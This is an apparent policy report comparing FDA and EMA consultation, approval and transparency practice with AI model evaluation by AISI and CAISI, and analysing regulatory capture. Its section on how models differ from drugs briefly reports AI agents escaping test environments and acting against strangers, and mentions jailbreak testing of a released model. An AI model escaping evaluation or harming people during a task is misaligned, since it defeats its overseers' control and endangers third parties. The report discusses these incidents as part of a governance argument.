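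Selection can also make advice look less useful than it is, because companies that skip it may need it less than companies developing something new. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* found that 78 applicants for cancer drugs in the EU had taken EMA advice at least once and 18 had not. Most of the 18 products were not new in their class. Their makers could copy the trial designs of earlier drugs and may have skipped advice because they already knew what the EMA wanted.

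Approval is also an imperfect measure of success because the EMA committee that gives the advice later evaluates the application, and it takes departures from its advice into account. Following the advice could therefore raise the approval rate without improving the trial, which would benefit the company but not patients.

A more convincing study would look at what companies changed after getting advice. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* came closer to this by following 59 medicines whose makers had asked the EMA about adaptive trials, which can change course as results come in. It checked which trials started, which adaptive features the companies finally used and whether these might have influenced approval. Researchers could compare each trial before and after the EMA's comments if they also had the original plans and the advice letters, but much of that material is confidential.

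### What stays secret before and after approval

Before approval, the FDA normally can't acknowledge that a company has applied, unless the application is already public knowledge. Skadden's *FDA Pivots on Publishing Complete Response Letters* (2025) traces this to two regulations, 21 CFR 314.430 for ordinary drugs and 21 CFR 601.51 for biological products. The FDA also keeps the existence of device Q-Submissions confidential. Anyone can request device meeting minutes under the Freedom of Information Act, but the FDA withholds exempt information, such as trade secrets.

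The EMA publishes slightly more about its advice while a drug is still in development. Every month it lists the advice it has given, with the general type of substance, the disease and a broad topic such as "clinical". Its *Scientific advice and protocol assistance* (2025) reports 698 procedures for that year. The EMA keeps the questions and answers secret, even from other companies working on the same disease.

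Much of the record becomes public after approval. For drugs, the FDA removes trade secrets and publishes an approval package that contains its reviewers' reports and often minutes of earlier meetings. For devices, it publishes summaries of the evidence. The EMA's public assessment report includes a short summary of the advice the company received.

The EMA and FDA differ most when a drug application is refused or withdrawn. According to a comparison by Lenarczyk and colleagues, reported in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026), the EMA usually publishes an assessment or a set of questions and answers in these cases. The FDA has no equivalent. It explains a refusal to the company in a "complete response letter", and until 2025 it published these letters only if it later approved the product.

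### What companies said about their refusals

While the FDA's refusal letters were secret, investors, doctors and patients had to rely on the company's own account. A 2015 analysis by FDA researchers, which the agency cited in July 2025, compared the letters with companies' announcements. The companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness, and about 40% of its calls for a new clinical trial.

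In their *BMJ* analysis, Lurie and colleagues examined 61 letters from 2008 to 2013. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among treated patients, and only one company mentioned this in its press release.

The 85% figure needs some care because a refusal letter can contain many separate points, and no press release would repeat them all. Results also depend on what counts as disclosure. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, a similar study of letters in which the FDA declined to begin a review, counted a general or partial mention of the FDA's reasons as disclosure. But it is hard to excuse leaving out a higher death rate or the need for a new trial, since either could change an investor's or a patient's decision.

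### The publication of refusal letters since 2025

The FDA published more than 200 refusal letters on 10 July 2025. Eglovitch (2025) noted in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all of them concerned products the agency later approved, and that most were already public in the approval packages. The release mainly made them easier to find.

The FDA made a bigger change in September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. Outsiders could now read the reasons for a refusal while the company was still deciding how to respond.

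The legal basis for publishing the letters was weak. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026) supported publication and wanted the FDA to extend it to all the products it regulates, but pointed out that the FDA had previously said it would need to change its regulations first. In spring 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed drug company. According to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update*, the petition identified 127 published letters about unapproved products, at least 36 of which revealed applications that had not been public before, so the FDA had apparently broken its own rule in more than a quarter of these cases.

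The petition also complained of poor redaction, citing confidential material in letters to Lykos Therapeutics and Stealth BioTherapeutics (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Capricor said that the FDA had published its letter without warning and had misinterpreted its data. Companies have an interest in making such complaints, but a short notice period would let them point out trade secrets and respond to the FDA's reasoning. Lenarczyk proposed a system like the EMA's, in which the company must justify each redaction and the agency makes the final decision.

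Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that the FDA's release of refusal letters broke the law and could hinder discussion between the agency and companies, according to RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law*. The concern about discussion would be stronger if the FDA had published minutes of early meetings, where a company may admit that it doesn't know how to design a trial. A refusal letter comes after the company has applied and the agency has decided, though it can refer to earlier meetings.

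The FDA stopped releasing letters in April 2026, after the petition. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reported that the agency posted another 14 on 10 July, days after confirming the pause. By then the FDA was planning a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and its former commissioner, Marty Makary, had asked Congress for explicit authority to publish. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) said the proposed rule was due in October.

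On 12 November the FDA again appeared to have paused its release of complete response letters, which explain why it turned down a drug, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). While the pause lasts, the public will again depend on companies for those explanations.

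## What carries over from medicine to AI and what does not

In both medical consultation and AI testing, a company shows a state body an unfinished product and hears what may be wrong with it. Unlike AISI and CAISI, a medicines regulator later decides whether the company can sell the product. Most of the other differences in the table follow from that one. The right-hand column describes British and American practice in late 2026. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers, though it doesn't require approval before release either.

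| | Drugs and devices (FDA, EMA) | AI models (AISI, CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Companies can skip consultation, but new drugs and high-risk devices need approval before sale | No general duty to consult or to get approval |
| Who sets the questions | The company; the regulator can raise others | The evaluator mostly chooses the tests; the developer decides how much access to give |
| Written record | Official minutes or an advice letter | No standard public form; some findings appear in system cards |
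| Deadline for the regulator | Usually 30 to 75 days at the FDA; about 40 to 70 at the EMA | None public; the US order caps access at 30 days |
| Agreed evidence standard | Trial design and endpoint, often settled before the trial | None public; the US has a classified threshold for cyber abilities |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Not for the evaluators; the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 |
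| Publication | Little before approval, much more afterwards; practice on refusals varies | Up to the evaluator, the developer and, in the US, the White House |
| Oversight after release | Regulators can require more studies, collect reports of harm and withdraw a product | Evaluators can test again but can't order changes |

One weakness in medicine is oversight after approval, which is patchier than the rules suggest. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

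### Advice without a decision behind it

Suppose, for illustration, that a drug maker is about to spend $100 million on a phase 3 trial and thinks there is a one in five chance that the FDA will reject its endpoint. Asking the FDA beforehand saves it $20 million on average and requires a briefing package and about ten weeks' wait. An AI developer that asks AISI whether its safety tests are adequate avoids no such loss, because AISI can't reject the model. The developer still benefits if testers find a flaw before criminals do, but it can also hire a private firm to look for flaws.

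An AI developer also risks less than a drug maker by withholding bad news. If a drug maker hides a safety problem at an early meeting, the FDA may refuse to approve the drug when it sees the data, whereas an AI developer that doesn't mention a worrying result to CAISI risks losing some goodwill.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm can launch it. The veto gives the regulator influence over how firms test, and makes them test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than they would set themselves. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with an agency they will soon need again. AI developers depend at least as heavily on their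 newest models, so a regulator with a veto would probably have strong influence over them. AISI and CAISI deal repeatedly with the same few developers but have no veto with which to reward good behaviour.

A veto also changes what happens when a test is inconclusive. In medicine the burden of proof is on the company, so an unclear result means more work before the product goes on sale, whereas an AI developer can release the model anyway. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of the model. If the release had required approval, an official could have insisted on two more weeks of testing.

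The US government can stop a release, as it showed with Fable 5, but it hasn't linked that power to testing. An FDA agreement on a trial's design gives a company some protection if officials change their minds, but Anthropic got no such protection from cooperating with government testers. American developers therefore risk having a release blocked, and they lack the protection that makes advice worth having.

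Consultation can work without a decision when the developer and the evaluator want the same thing. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, although no law required it to. It works less well when the evaluator wants to test for longer, delay the launch or publish findings that embarrass the developer. Anthropic faced no legal consequences for releasing Mythos 5.1 without AISI.

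Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that it builds skill and trust that a law would need anyway. The history of drug regulation partly supports them. As Carpenter and Ezell recount, the US began in 1906 with a law that let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block them beforehand. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, and both changes relied on advances in pharmacology and statistics.

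The reply is convincing about skill. AISI made serious mistakes in July 2026 while running a test it had chosen to run, and it would have found them harder to correct if the law had already required it to test every new model by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a related problem with a proposal to make CAISI evaluations compulsory before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The rule would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

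The argument about trust is weaker. Developers may be open with evaluators partly because evaluators can't stop a launch, and they might become less open under a law. Lawmakers also can't learn much from tests whose results stay inside the government. Carpenter and Ezell also see a danger in learning gradually, because one of the most severe risks might materialise first and may be hard to recover from.

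### How a model differs from a drug

A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but an AI model can change within weeks, and customers can change it further by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. Regulators would have to decide which changes create a new product. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators would also find it harder to combine evidence, because thousands of patients who take one drug have comparable experiences, while reports about differently modified models may not be comparable.

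The medical timetable is also too slow, since an AI developer could have its next model almost ready by the time of an end-of-phase-2 meeting. The FDA's change control plans for devices are a better precedent. A developer and an evaluator could agree in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of change to a model.

A drug application names a disease and a group of patients, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the AI industry, concluded that the FDA's approach carries over best to finished applications and could prove intractable for the underlying models. Reviewing applications makes sense for a chatbot that advises patients on doses. It helps less with the dangers that AISI and CAISI mainly test for, because no company seeks approval to sell a model for harmful uses such as hacking. For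 those dangers, evaluators have to study the model itself, but they can ask a narrower question than whether it is safe, such as how much it helps a novice plan a particular attack.

The lack of an accepted endpoint is harder to overcome. Researchers have measured liver damage from drugs for decades, and regulators know most of what can go wrong and roughly how often. Carpenter and Ezell compare attacks by AI testers with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before 2008. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, because testers tend to check for disasters they have already imagined.

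Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes an exception for cyber security, because a model's ability to exploit a given software flaw can be tested fairly objectively and a regulator could base a threshold on it. That is true of the ability itself, but a release decision also requires a comparison with other models, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. A usable endpoint would therefore have to specify both the task and the baseline for comparison.

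AI tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Drug trials put volunteers at risk, but they have consented and doctors monitor them. When AISI lost control of its test in July, the agents acted against strangers. Khanna wrote that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment the following month.

Finally, a drug that fails in development usually does no further harm, but an unreleased AI model can. A thief can copy it, or it may cause damage itself, as OpenAI's models did that summer when they escaped during an internal evaluation. Medicine's controls start long before sale, since a company needs the FDA's permission even to study a new drug in people. That precedent supports testing AI models before developers use them internally.

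### The debate over approval before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) made an early detailed case for an approval gate. It drew on interviews with 20 experts and compared foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It found the models at least as complex, more novel and potentially just as dangerous. It recommended requiring developers to prove a model's safety before selling it. Outside auditors would be involved, and high-risk applications would face a second gate. Regulators would also get advance notice of large training runs and strong powers to demand evidence. The FDA can inspect a drug company's data and systems at will.

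The institute acknowledged that compliance costs could favour large companies, that tests designed for narrow medical uses would miss some risks of general models, and that a regulator might depend too heavily on the industry's expertise.

Carpenter and Ezell were more cautious. They thought the conditions for effective approval regulation might not exist yet, mainly because regulators would struggle to enforce testing and had no established indicators of catastrophic risk. Regulators can often detect the training of a leading model by the computing power it uses, but this gets harder if training becomes cheap enough for many small laboratories. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, though Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe's drug rules were once looser than America's and became stricter over time.

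Both papers leave room for a gradual approach. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes one in which governments make some preparations urgently and seriously pursue others before they apply approval rules to frontier models. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* answers the complaint that such rules are too rigid by pointing to endpoints, which let a regulator fit the required evidence to the product.

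Opponents object to officials having the power to block AI services at all. Marchand, in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, warns that officials could block services that would save patients' lives because they suspect the services might one day give harmful advice. The worry is fair, because the public notices an accident with an approved product more easily than the benefits lost when officials refuse one. The objection is stronger against requiring approval for every AI service than against requiring it for a handful of models with dangerous cyber abilities.

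In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects an "FDA for AI" to end in regulatory capture, legal uncertainty and the punishment of companies out of political favour. But Londoño considers the informal American system worse, because a process set up by Congress would at least include public reasons for decisions, a right of appeal and limits on what officials can do. Londoño opposes pre-approval and so has no obvious reason to overstate its merits, which makes this a serious criticism of the current arrangement.

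*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, favours compulsory vetting but shares part of the concern. Giving CAISI the power to block releases could let the White House interfere as it did with Fable 5. The FDA can also take years to decide, while developers release new models every few months.

A gate would also cost money. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants it raised to at least $100 million a year. The FDA had about $8 billion in 2023, around half of it from fees companies must pay. CAISI would need far less, since the FDA also covers food and thousands of medical products, but it could hardly review every leading model on its present budget.

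### Calls for required testing in 2026

Drug-style approval for AI models briefly had support inside the White House. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying a process to release AI models only once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Executive Order 14409 then stated that it created no such requirement. Just Security objects that a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer that is reckless or that stops cooperating.

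In July a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Act would base a developer's duties on its size, according to the Office of Congressman Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The government would license private auditors, which Sexton calls independent verification organisations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model, even during development. But the Act would not require anyone to decide before each launch whether the model should be released.

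The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece on the Obernolte-Trahan proposal, argues for licensed auditors over a better-funded CAISI because accepted tests don't exist yet. The lack of accepted tests is a reason to let several organisations experiment, but not to let developers choose and pay their own examiners. Sexton warns that such auditors could become rubber stamps.

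The pressure grew after that summer's escapes. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the five Democratic senators who had questioned the restrictions on Anthropic called for clear standards. According to CyberScoop, they complained that the administration had negotiated with the company in private. They also warned that inconsistent rules could push customers towards foreign models, including Chinese ones, a variation on the usual argument that regulation helps China.

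By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew on a Reuters story. Developers could challenge a decision in federal court, and the draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government should have or who would run the tests. Two days after Stan's article, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to require independent evaluations before developers use models internally and again before release. It also opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

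On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that developers not release covered models until an independent audit confirms that the models meet federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

Six days later Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Their requests, as described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, focused more on building government capacity than on compelling developers. They asked for faster work on standards, a sufficient budget and expert staff for CAISI, and federal laboratories able to test models independently. *Senators press Trump admin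 to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the standards would cover security at the sites where developers train and test models, and that universities and other qualified outsiders would join the testing.

Johnson also describes why outsiders want their own access. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that METR had investigated one of OpenAI's incidents at the company's invitation, and that nondisclosure agreements limit what METR's researchers can say.

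A duty to submit models for testing would be easier to introduce now than a general veto. It would have prevented Anthropic from bypassing a government evaluator, and it wouldn't require an agreed measure of catastrophic risk. But developers could still ignore the findings, and testers would need more money to meet their deadlines. For cyber abilities, where tests are better, a veto with published reasons and a right of appeal is at least workable.

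### Procedures that need no licensing law

A standard request form would be the easiest thing to borrow. The developer would state the model version, the planned release dates, the safeguards on the test copy, the changes it still expects to make and the problems it already knows about. It could add its own questions, up to a limit like the FDA's ten. But evaluators should remain free to choose other tests, because a developer can use its questions to steer them away from a weakness.

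Fixed reply times would help both sides plan. They would have to be much shorter than the FDA's, and the developer would have to commit to something in return, such as freezing the model or reporting every change. A strict deadline could also lead an evaluator with a small staff to run shallow tests, so evaluators should be allowed to reply that they can't finish a test in time.

Agreed minutes might be the most valuable of the four. A page of notes that both sides had approved the same day could have settled much of the dispute over what officials told Anthropic before the directive on Fable 5. A small institute could save work by letting the company draft the minutes, as the FDA does for devices. They should also record disagreements, as the medical minutes do.

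The last item is a short public summary after release, similar to the account of scientific advice in the EMA's assessment reports. It could cover the test conditions and any changes the developer made. AISI could start publishing these summaries once developers agree. CAISI would probably need the White House to lift its June instruction first, which officials could do without an act of Congress.

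For a covered model in the US, the whole process could fit into the order's 30 days. This timetable is illustrative:

- Ten days before access, the developer sends the form. CAISI replies within three days.
- Testing starts on day 0, and the developer gets written findings on day 20.
- The two sides meet on day 22 and approve minutes by day 24.
- The developer has until day 30 to fix problems or postpone the release to trusted partners.
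- CAISI publishes the summary when the model reaches the public.

Evaluators and developers could also borrow something like a clinical trial's endpoint. Developers already publish thresholds in their safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber security. Before testing starts, the two sides could write down which results would show that a model had crossed one. The agreement wouldn't bind the developer, but it would make an awkward result harder to reinterpret afterwards.

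Existing powers also allow stronger incentives. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes that CAISI develop standard methods and disclosure formats, and that federal agencies buy only from developers that have completed an evaluation and received approval for release. It also suggests using the Defense Production Act to require reports on cyber, biological and similar risks. A contract condition would make federal sales depend on the evaluator's verdict, giving that verdict some of the force that an approval decision has in medicine. It would have little effect on a developer that doesn't want government business.

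## The risk of capture by companies and by politicians

Government evaluators depend on developers for access to models and on politicians for funding, so both can influence what evaluators find or publish. Scholars call it regulatory capture when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. AISI and CAISI don't regulate anyone, but a captured evaluator could still do harm by reassuring people about a dangerous model. So far there is little public evidence that developers have captured either institute, but much more that the White House has tightened its control over CAISI.

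### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in 1971, although his article never used that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works "primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was occupational licensing, which can keep newcomers out of a trade.

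Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard of proof. (Carpenter later co-wrote *An FDA for AI*.) They want anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

- an account of the public interest that critics could test and reject
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

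This standard requires more than evidence that an industry benefits from a policy or had a motive to influence it. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the point with an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to get the new railroad commission abolished. Olney thought the commission was useful because it "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision" while supervising very little. The letter shows only that one lawyer expected capture, though scholars have often cited it as proof that capture happened.

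The hardest part of the test is identifying the public interest. Engstrom (2013) notes that any claim of capture depends on a difficult judgement about what policy would otherwise have been. In the online publication ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking for the public interest in the laws Congress has passed. That doesn't help much with AI evaluators, because the British and American governments set up their institutes without a founding statute.

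Capture can also be partial. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter consider a policy with benefits B and costs K, where capture causes a further loss C. The policy is worth keeping as long as B − K − C stays above some minimum. Capture is weak if this value is still above the minimum and strong if it has fallen below.

False reassurance is the worst thing a captured evaluator could produce, because it can leave the public worse off than having no testing programme. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $20 million. If developers persuade the evaluator to skip some awkward tests, and this loses $30 million of the benefit, the public still gains $50 million. But if lenient reports also lead customers to drop their own precautions, and the total loss reaches $90 million, the public would be $10 million worse off than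 with no programme.

Stigler worried mainly about companies that use regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules or enforcement weakened, has become more common. Both are possible in AI. A secret review process that only the largest developers understand could keep out smaller ones, while short tests with unpublished results would suit every developer.

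Accusations of capture are poor evidence by themselves. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022) examined 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents and found that interest groups that didn't get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured, even when all the groups had the same definition of capture. In AI policy, for example, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks opposed most of the rules that Anthropic supported.

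### Five routes to capture

The literature describes several ways in which an industry can gain influence over an agency:

- **Information:** The agency depends on companies for data and explanations that it can't get elsewhere.
- **Money:** Companies pay part of the agency's costs or can affect its budget.
- **Jobs:** Staff come from the industry or hope to work there later.
- **Shared outlook:** After years of contact, staff come to see problems as the companies do. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture.
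- **Political pressure:** Companies threaten the agency with lawsuits or political trouble, or ask politicians to overrule it.

Information is the easiest of these to misread. Moss and Carpenter explain that an honest regulator in a complex field may have to rely on companies for specialised knowledge, and its decisions may then seem to favour them. The public may still be better off than with a ban or no regulation. According to a reply to Stigler in ProMarket, regulators' beliefs about what will work usually matter a great deal, so researchers should ask where those beliefs come from and which information regulators find credible.

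### User fees and later jobs at the FDA

Drug regulation offers some of the best evidence on the risk of capture through funding. Congress has let the FDA charge drug makers fees since 1992. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020) reported in *JAMA* that these fees rose from an average of $66 million a year in 1993–1997 to $820 million in 2013–2017. By the early 2020s, fees paid for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The EMA gets roughly nine-tenths of its income from fees.

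Companies owe the FDA its fees by law, so they can't withhold them to punish a refusal. Their influence is less direct, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed parts of the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines that came with the fees caused harm by making reviewers hurry, even if nobody favoured a particular company.

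In the *BMJ*, Bien and Prasad (2016) traced the careers of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. Two years later, the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 16 medical examiners who had worked on 28 drug approvals and then left for new jobs. Eleven of them were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated.

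These numbers show how common the move is but not whether it affected any decision. A cancer specialist who leaves the FDA has few other places to use the same skills. Studies of decisions at other agencies disagree. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms defending its targets had, if anything, been tougher enforcers. Tough enforcement can show future employers how good a lawyer is. The prospect of a job with a developer could make AI evaluators more lenient, but it could also make them tougher, since a developer might want to hire the person who broke its safeguards.

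### What congressional investigators found about Aduhelm

The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm is the best-documented recent case of a regulator working very closely with a company. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two phase 3 trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. Biogen later found that patients on a high dose in one of the trials seemed to have declined more slowly, and it worked with FDA staff to interpret this result.

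*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a December 2022 report on an investigation by two House committees, identified at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the 12 months from July 2019. Nobody knows the real total, because the FDA hadn't kept proper records of its informal contacts. Agency staff and Biogen also spent months preparing a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers. Ten of the eleven advisers voted against treating the one favourable trial as primary evidence that Aduhelm worked, and the other was uncertain.

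The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, a route it hadn't asked its advisers about. This route lets the FDA approve drugs for serious diseases based on a marker likely to predict a benefit, in this case a reduction in the protein amyloid in the brain. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. The investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and recommended that the FDA document all its important contacts with companies.

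The FDA replied that it based the decision on science and that talking often with companies is part of its job. Its internal review had found the contacts appropriate. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the Aduhelm approval comes close to capture but leaves room for doubt. Biogen acted deliberately, and the agency departed from its usual practice in Biogen's favour. But patient groups also pressed for approval, and some officials believed that the marker was good enough. Without records of the informal contacts, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, which is a strong reason to keep them.

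One bad case is also weak evidence about the agency as a whole. The inspector general of the US health department later examined 24 drugs that had received accelerated approval and raised concerns about three, including Aduhelm.

### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

In 2017 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, opened an inquiry into the advice that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives companies before they submit applications. Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman at the time, accepted that this advice helped bring useful medicines to patients. The worry was that regulators might not judge an application fairly after helping the company to prepare it. An expert who had approved a trial's design might later be reluctant to criticise it, and the public might suspect bias even where there was none.

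O'Reilly closed the inquiry in July 2019. She suggested that, as far as possible, the experts who advise a company should not also lead the evaluation of the same drug. She also suggested that the EMA keep a detailed log of its advice and publish it once it has decided on the application. The suggestions were not binding, and the EMA still lets one person do both jobs.

### The case for close contact

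Close contact has benefits. According to Darrow and colleagues, the FDA took more than three years on average to review a new drug in 1983 and less than one year in 2017. Fees paid for many of the extra reviewers, and early meetings reduced surprises in applications. Patients who needed those drugs benefited from the shorter wait, but the total time from the first human trials to approval stayed at about eight years, so the benefit was smaller than one would expect from the review times.

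Moss and Carpenter cite work by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar that found the FDA and two other public health agencies more independent of industry than the federal agency that oversees gun dealers. Cuéllar attributed this to the scientific expertise they had built up and to their ties with many outside groups, which kept them from depending on any single one.

People can also suspect capture where there is little evidence of it. Scholars long believed that radio companies had captured the Federal Radio Commission in 1927, because it refused to open more frequencies to competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the records and found no sign of improper influence. Nearly every interested group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

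### Where AI evaluators depend on developers

AI evaluators depend on companies for information more than the FDA does. A drug company has to give the FDA its data before it can sell its product, whereas an AI developer can decline to share a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. AISI can test released models without permission, but it depends on the developer for versions with reduced safeguards. Evaluators know that the company decides whether to consult them again, so they have a reason to avoid offending it even if it never threatens to end their access.

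Developers have less influence through money. Taxpayers fund both institutes, and neither charges developers a fee. But after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic offered the US government technical staff and substantial computing power for its tests. In Britain, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers of the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund that AISI launched in July 2025. That money goes to outside researchers rather than to the people who test Claude. The offer of computing power is more worrying, because a small institute could come to rely on it for its core work.

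Staff move between AI developers and government in both directions. AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, signed its 2024 agreement with Anthropic and joined the company after leaving government in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would donate the pay to charity. There is no public evidence that any of these moves affected a test. Not everyone who leaves government joins a developer. CSIS (2026) announced in October that Chris Fall, who directed CAISI until July 2026, had joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

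Hiring from developers is hard to avoid, since few other people know how to test a frontier model. An institute that refused to hire from developers might end up more dependent on them, because its staff would need the companies to explain their systems.

A shared outlook is harder to document. Evaluators and developers attend the same conferences, use many of the same methods and often worry about the same risks. AISI ran its attack simulations on Astra with Petri, a tool that Anthropic originally built. Anthropic published the code, so AISI could check how the tool worked, and in this case it produced an awkward result for one of Anthropic's rivals. A more serious problem would arise if evaluators neglected risks that developers don't study. A finding that a company was releasing models too quickly would be harder to fit into its own safety work than tests of cyber attacks and jailbreaks.

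Developers also lobby over what the institutes should do. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 organisations that asked Congress to give the American institute a permanent legal basis. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government, perhaps through a redesigned institute, should get relief from state AI laws. ABC News reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

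A cynic could read this as Olney's advice applied to AI, with a friendly federal evaluator protecting companies from stricter state laws. OpenAI's 2025 proposal fits that reading quite well, because companies would have taken voluntary tests in exchange for exemption from binding rules. The requests for funding fit it less well, because critics of the industry also want a larger CAISI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants much stricter oversight, helped organise the 2024 letter. As with the radio commission, broad support makes it hard to treat the industry's support as a sign of capture.

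### Testing the claim against the record

The change to the American review period comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Some industry officials lobbied for a shorter window, and the final order cut the draft's 90 days to 30. But it is doubtful that the change went against the public interest, because a 90-day review might have outlasted some models. Sacks's objections may also have had more influence than the companies'.

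The halt on CAISI's publications is weaker evidence of capture by industry, although it benefits American developers. White House officials ordered it, and no public source shows that a developer asked for it.

AISI has published several findings that developers can't have welcomed, including an incident report that named Anthropic and OpenAI models. Its critical report on Astra appeared four days after Politico revealed that the White House wanted developers to withhold new models from AISI. An institute afraid of losing access would have had good reason to delay the report by a few weeks.

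This doesn't prove that AISI is always so frank. Outsiders can't see any findings it withheld or sentences it softened. An evaluator could also criticize technical flaws harshly but avoid asking whether the company should have released the model. Still, a captured institute would be unlikely to have produced this record, and there is at most evidence of the weak kind of capture by developers.

### Political control of CAISI

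Political control carries a separate risk that officials could change or bury a technical finding because it is inconvenient. A White House that sets CAISI's priorities is doing nothing improper, since voters elect governments partly to direct public agencies. Changing or burying a finding may help the industry, but it can also hurt a company that is out of favour. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers such cases only if the industry is behind them. In a study that Moss and Carpenter cite, Gordon and Hafer showed political influence of this kind in mine safety, where political appointees affected the enforcement of rules over and above any influence from mining companies.

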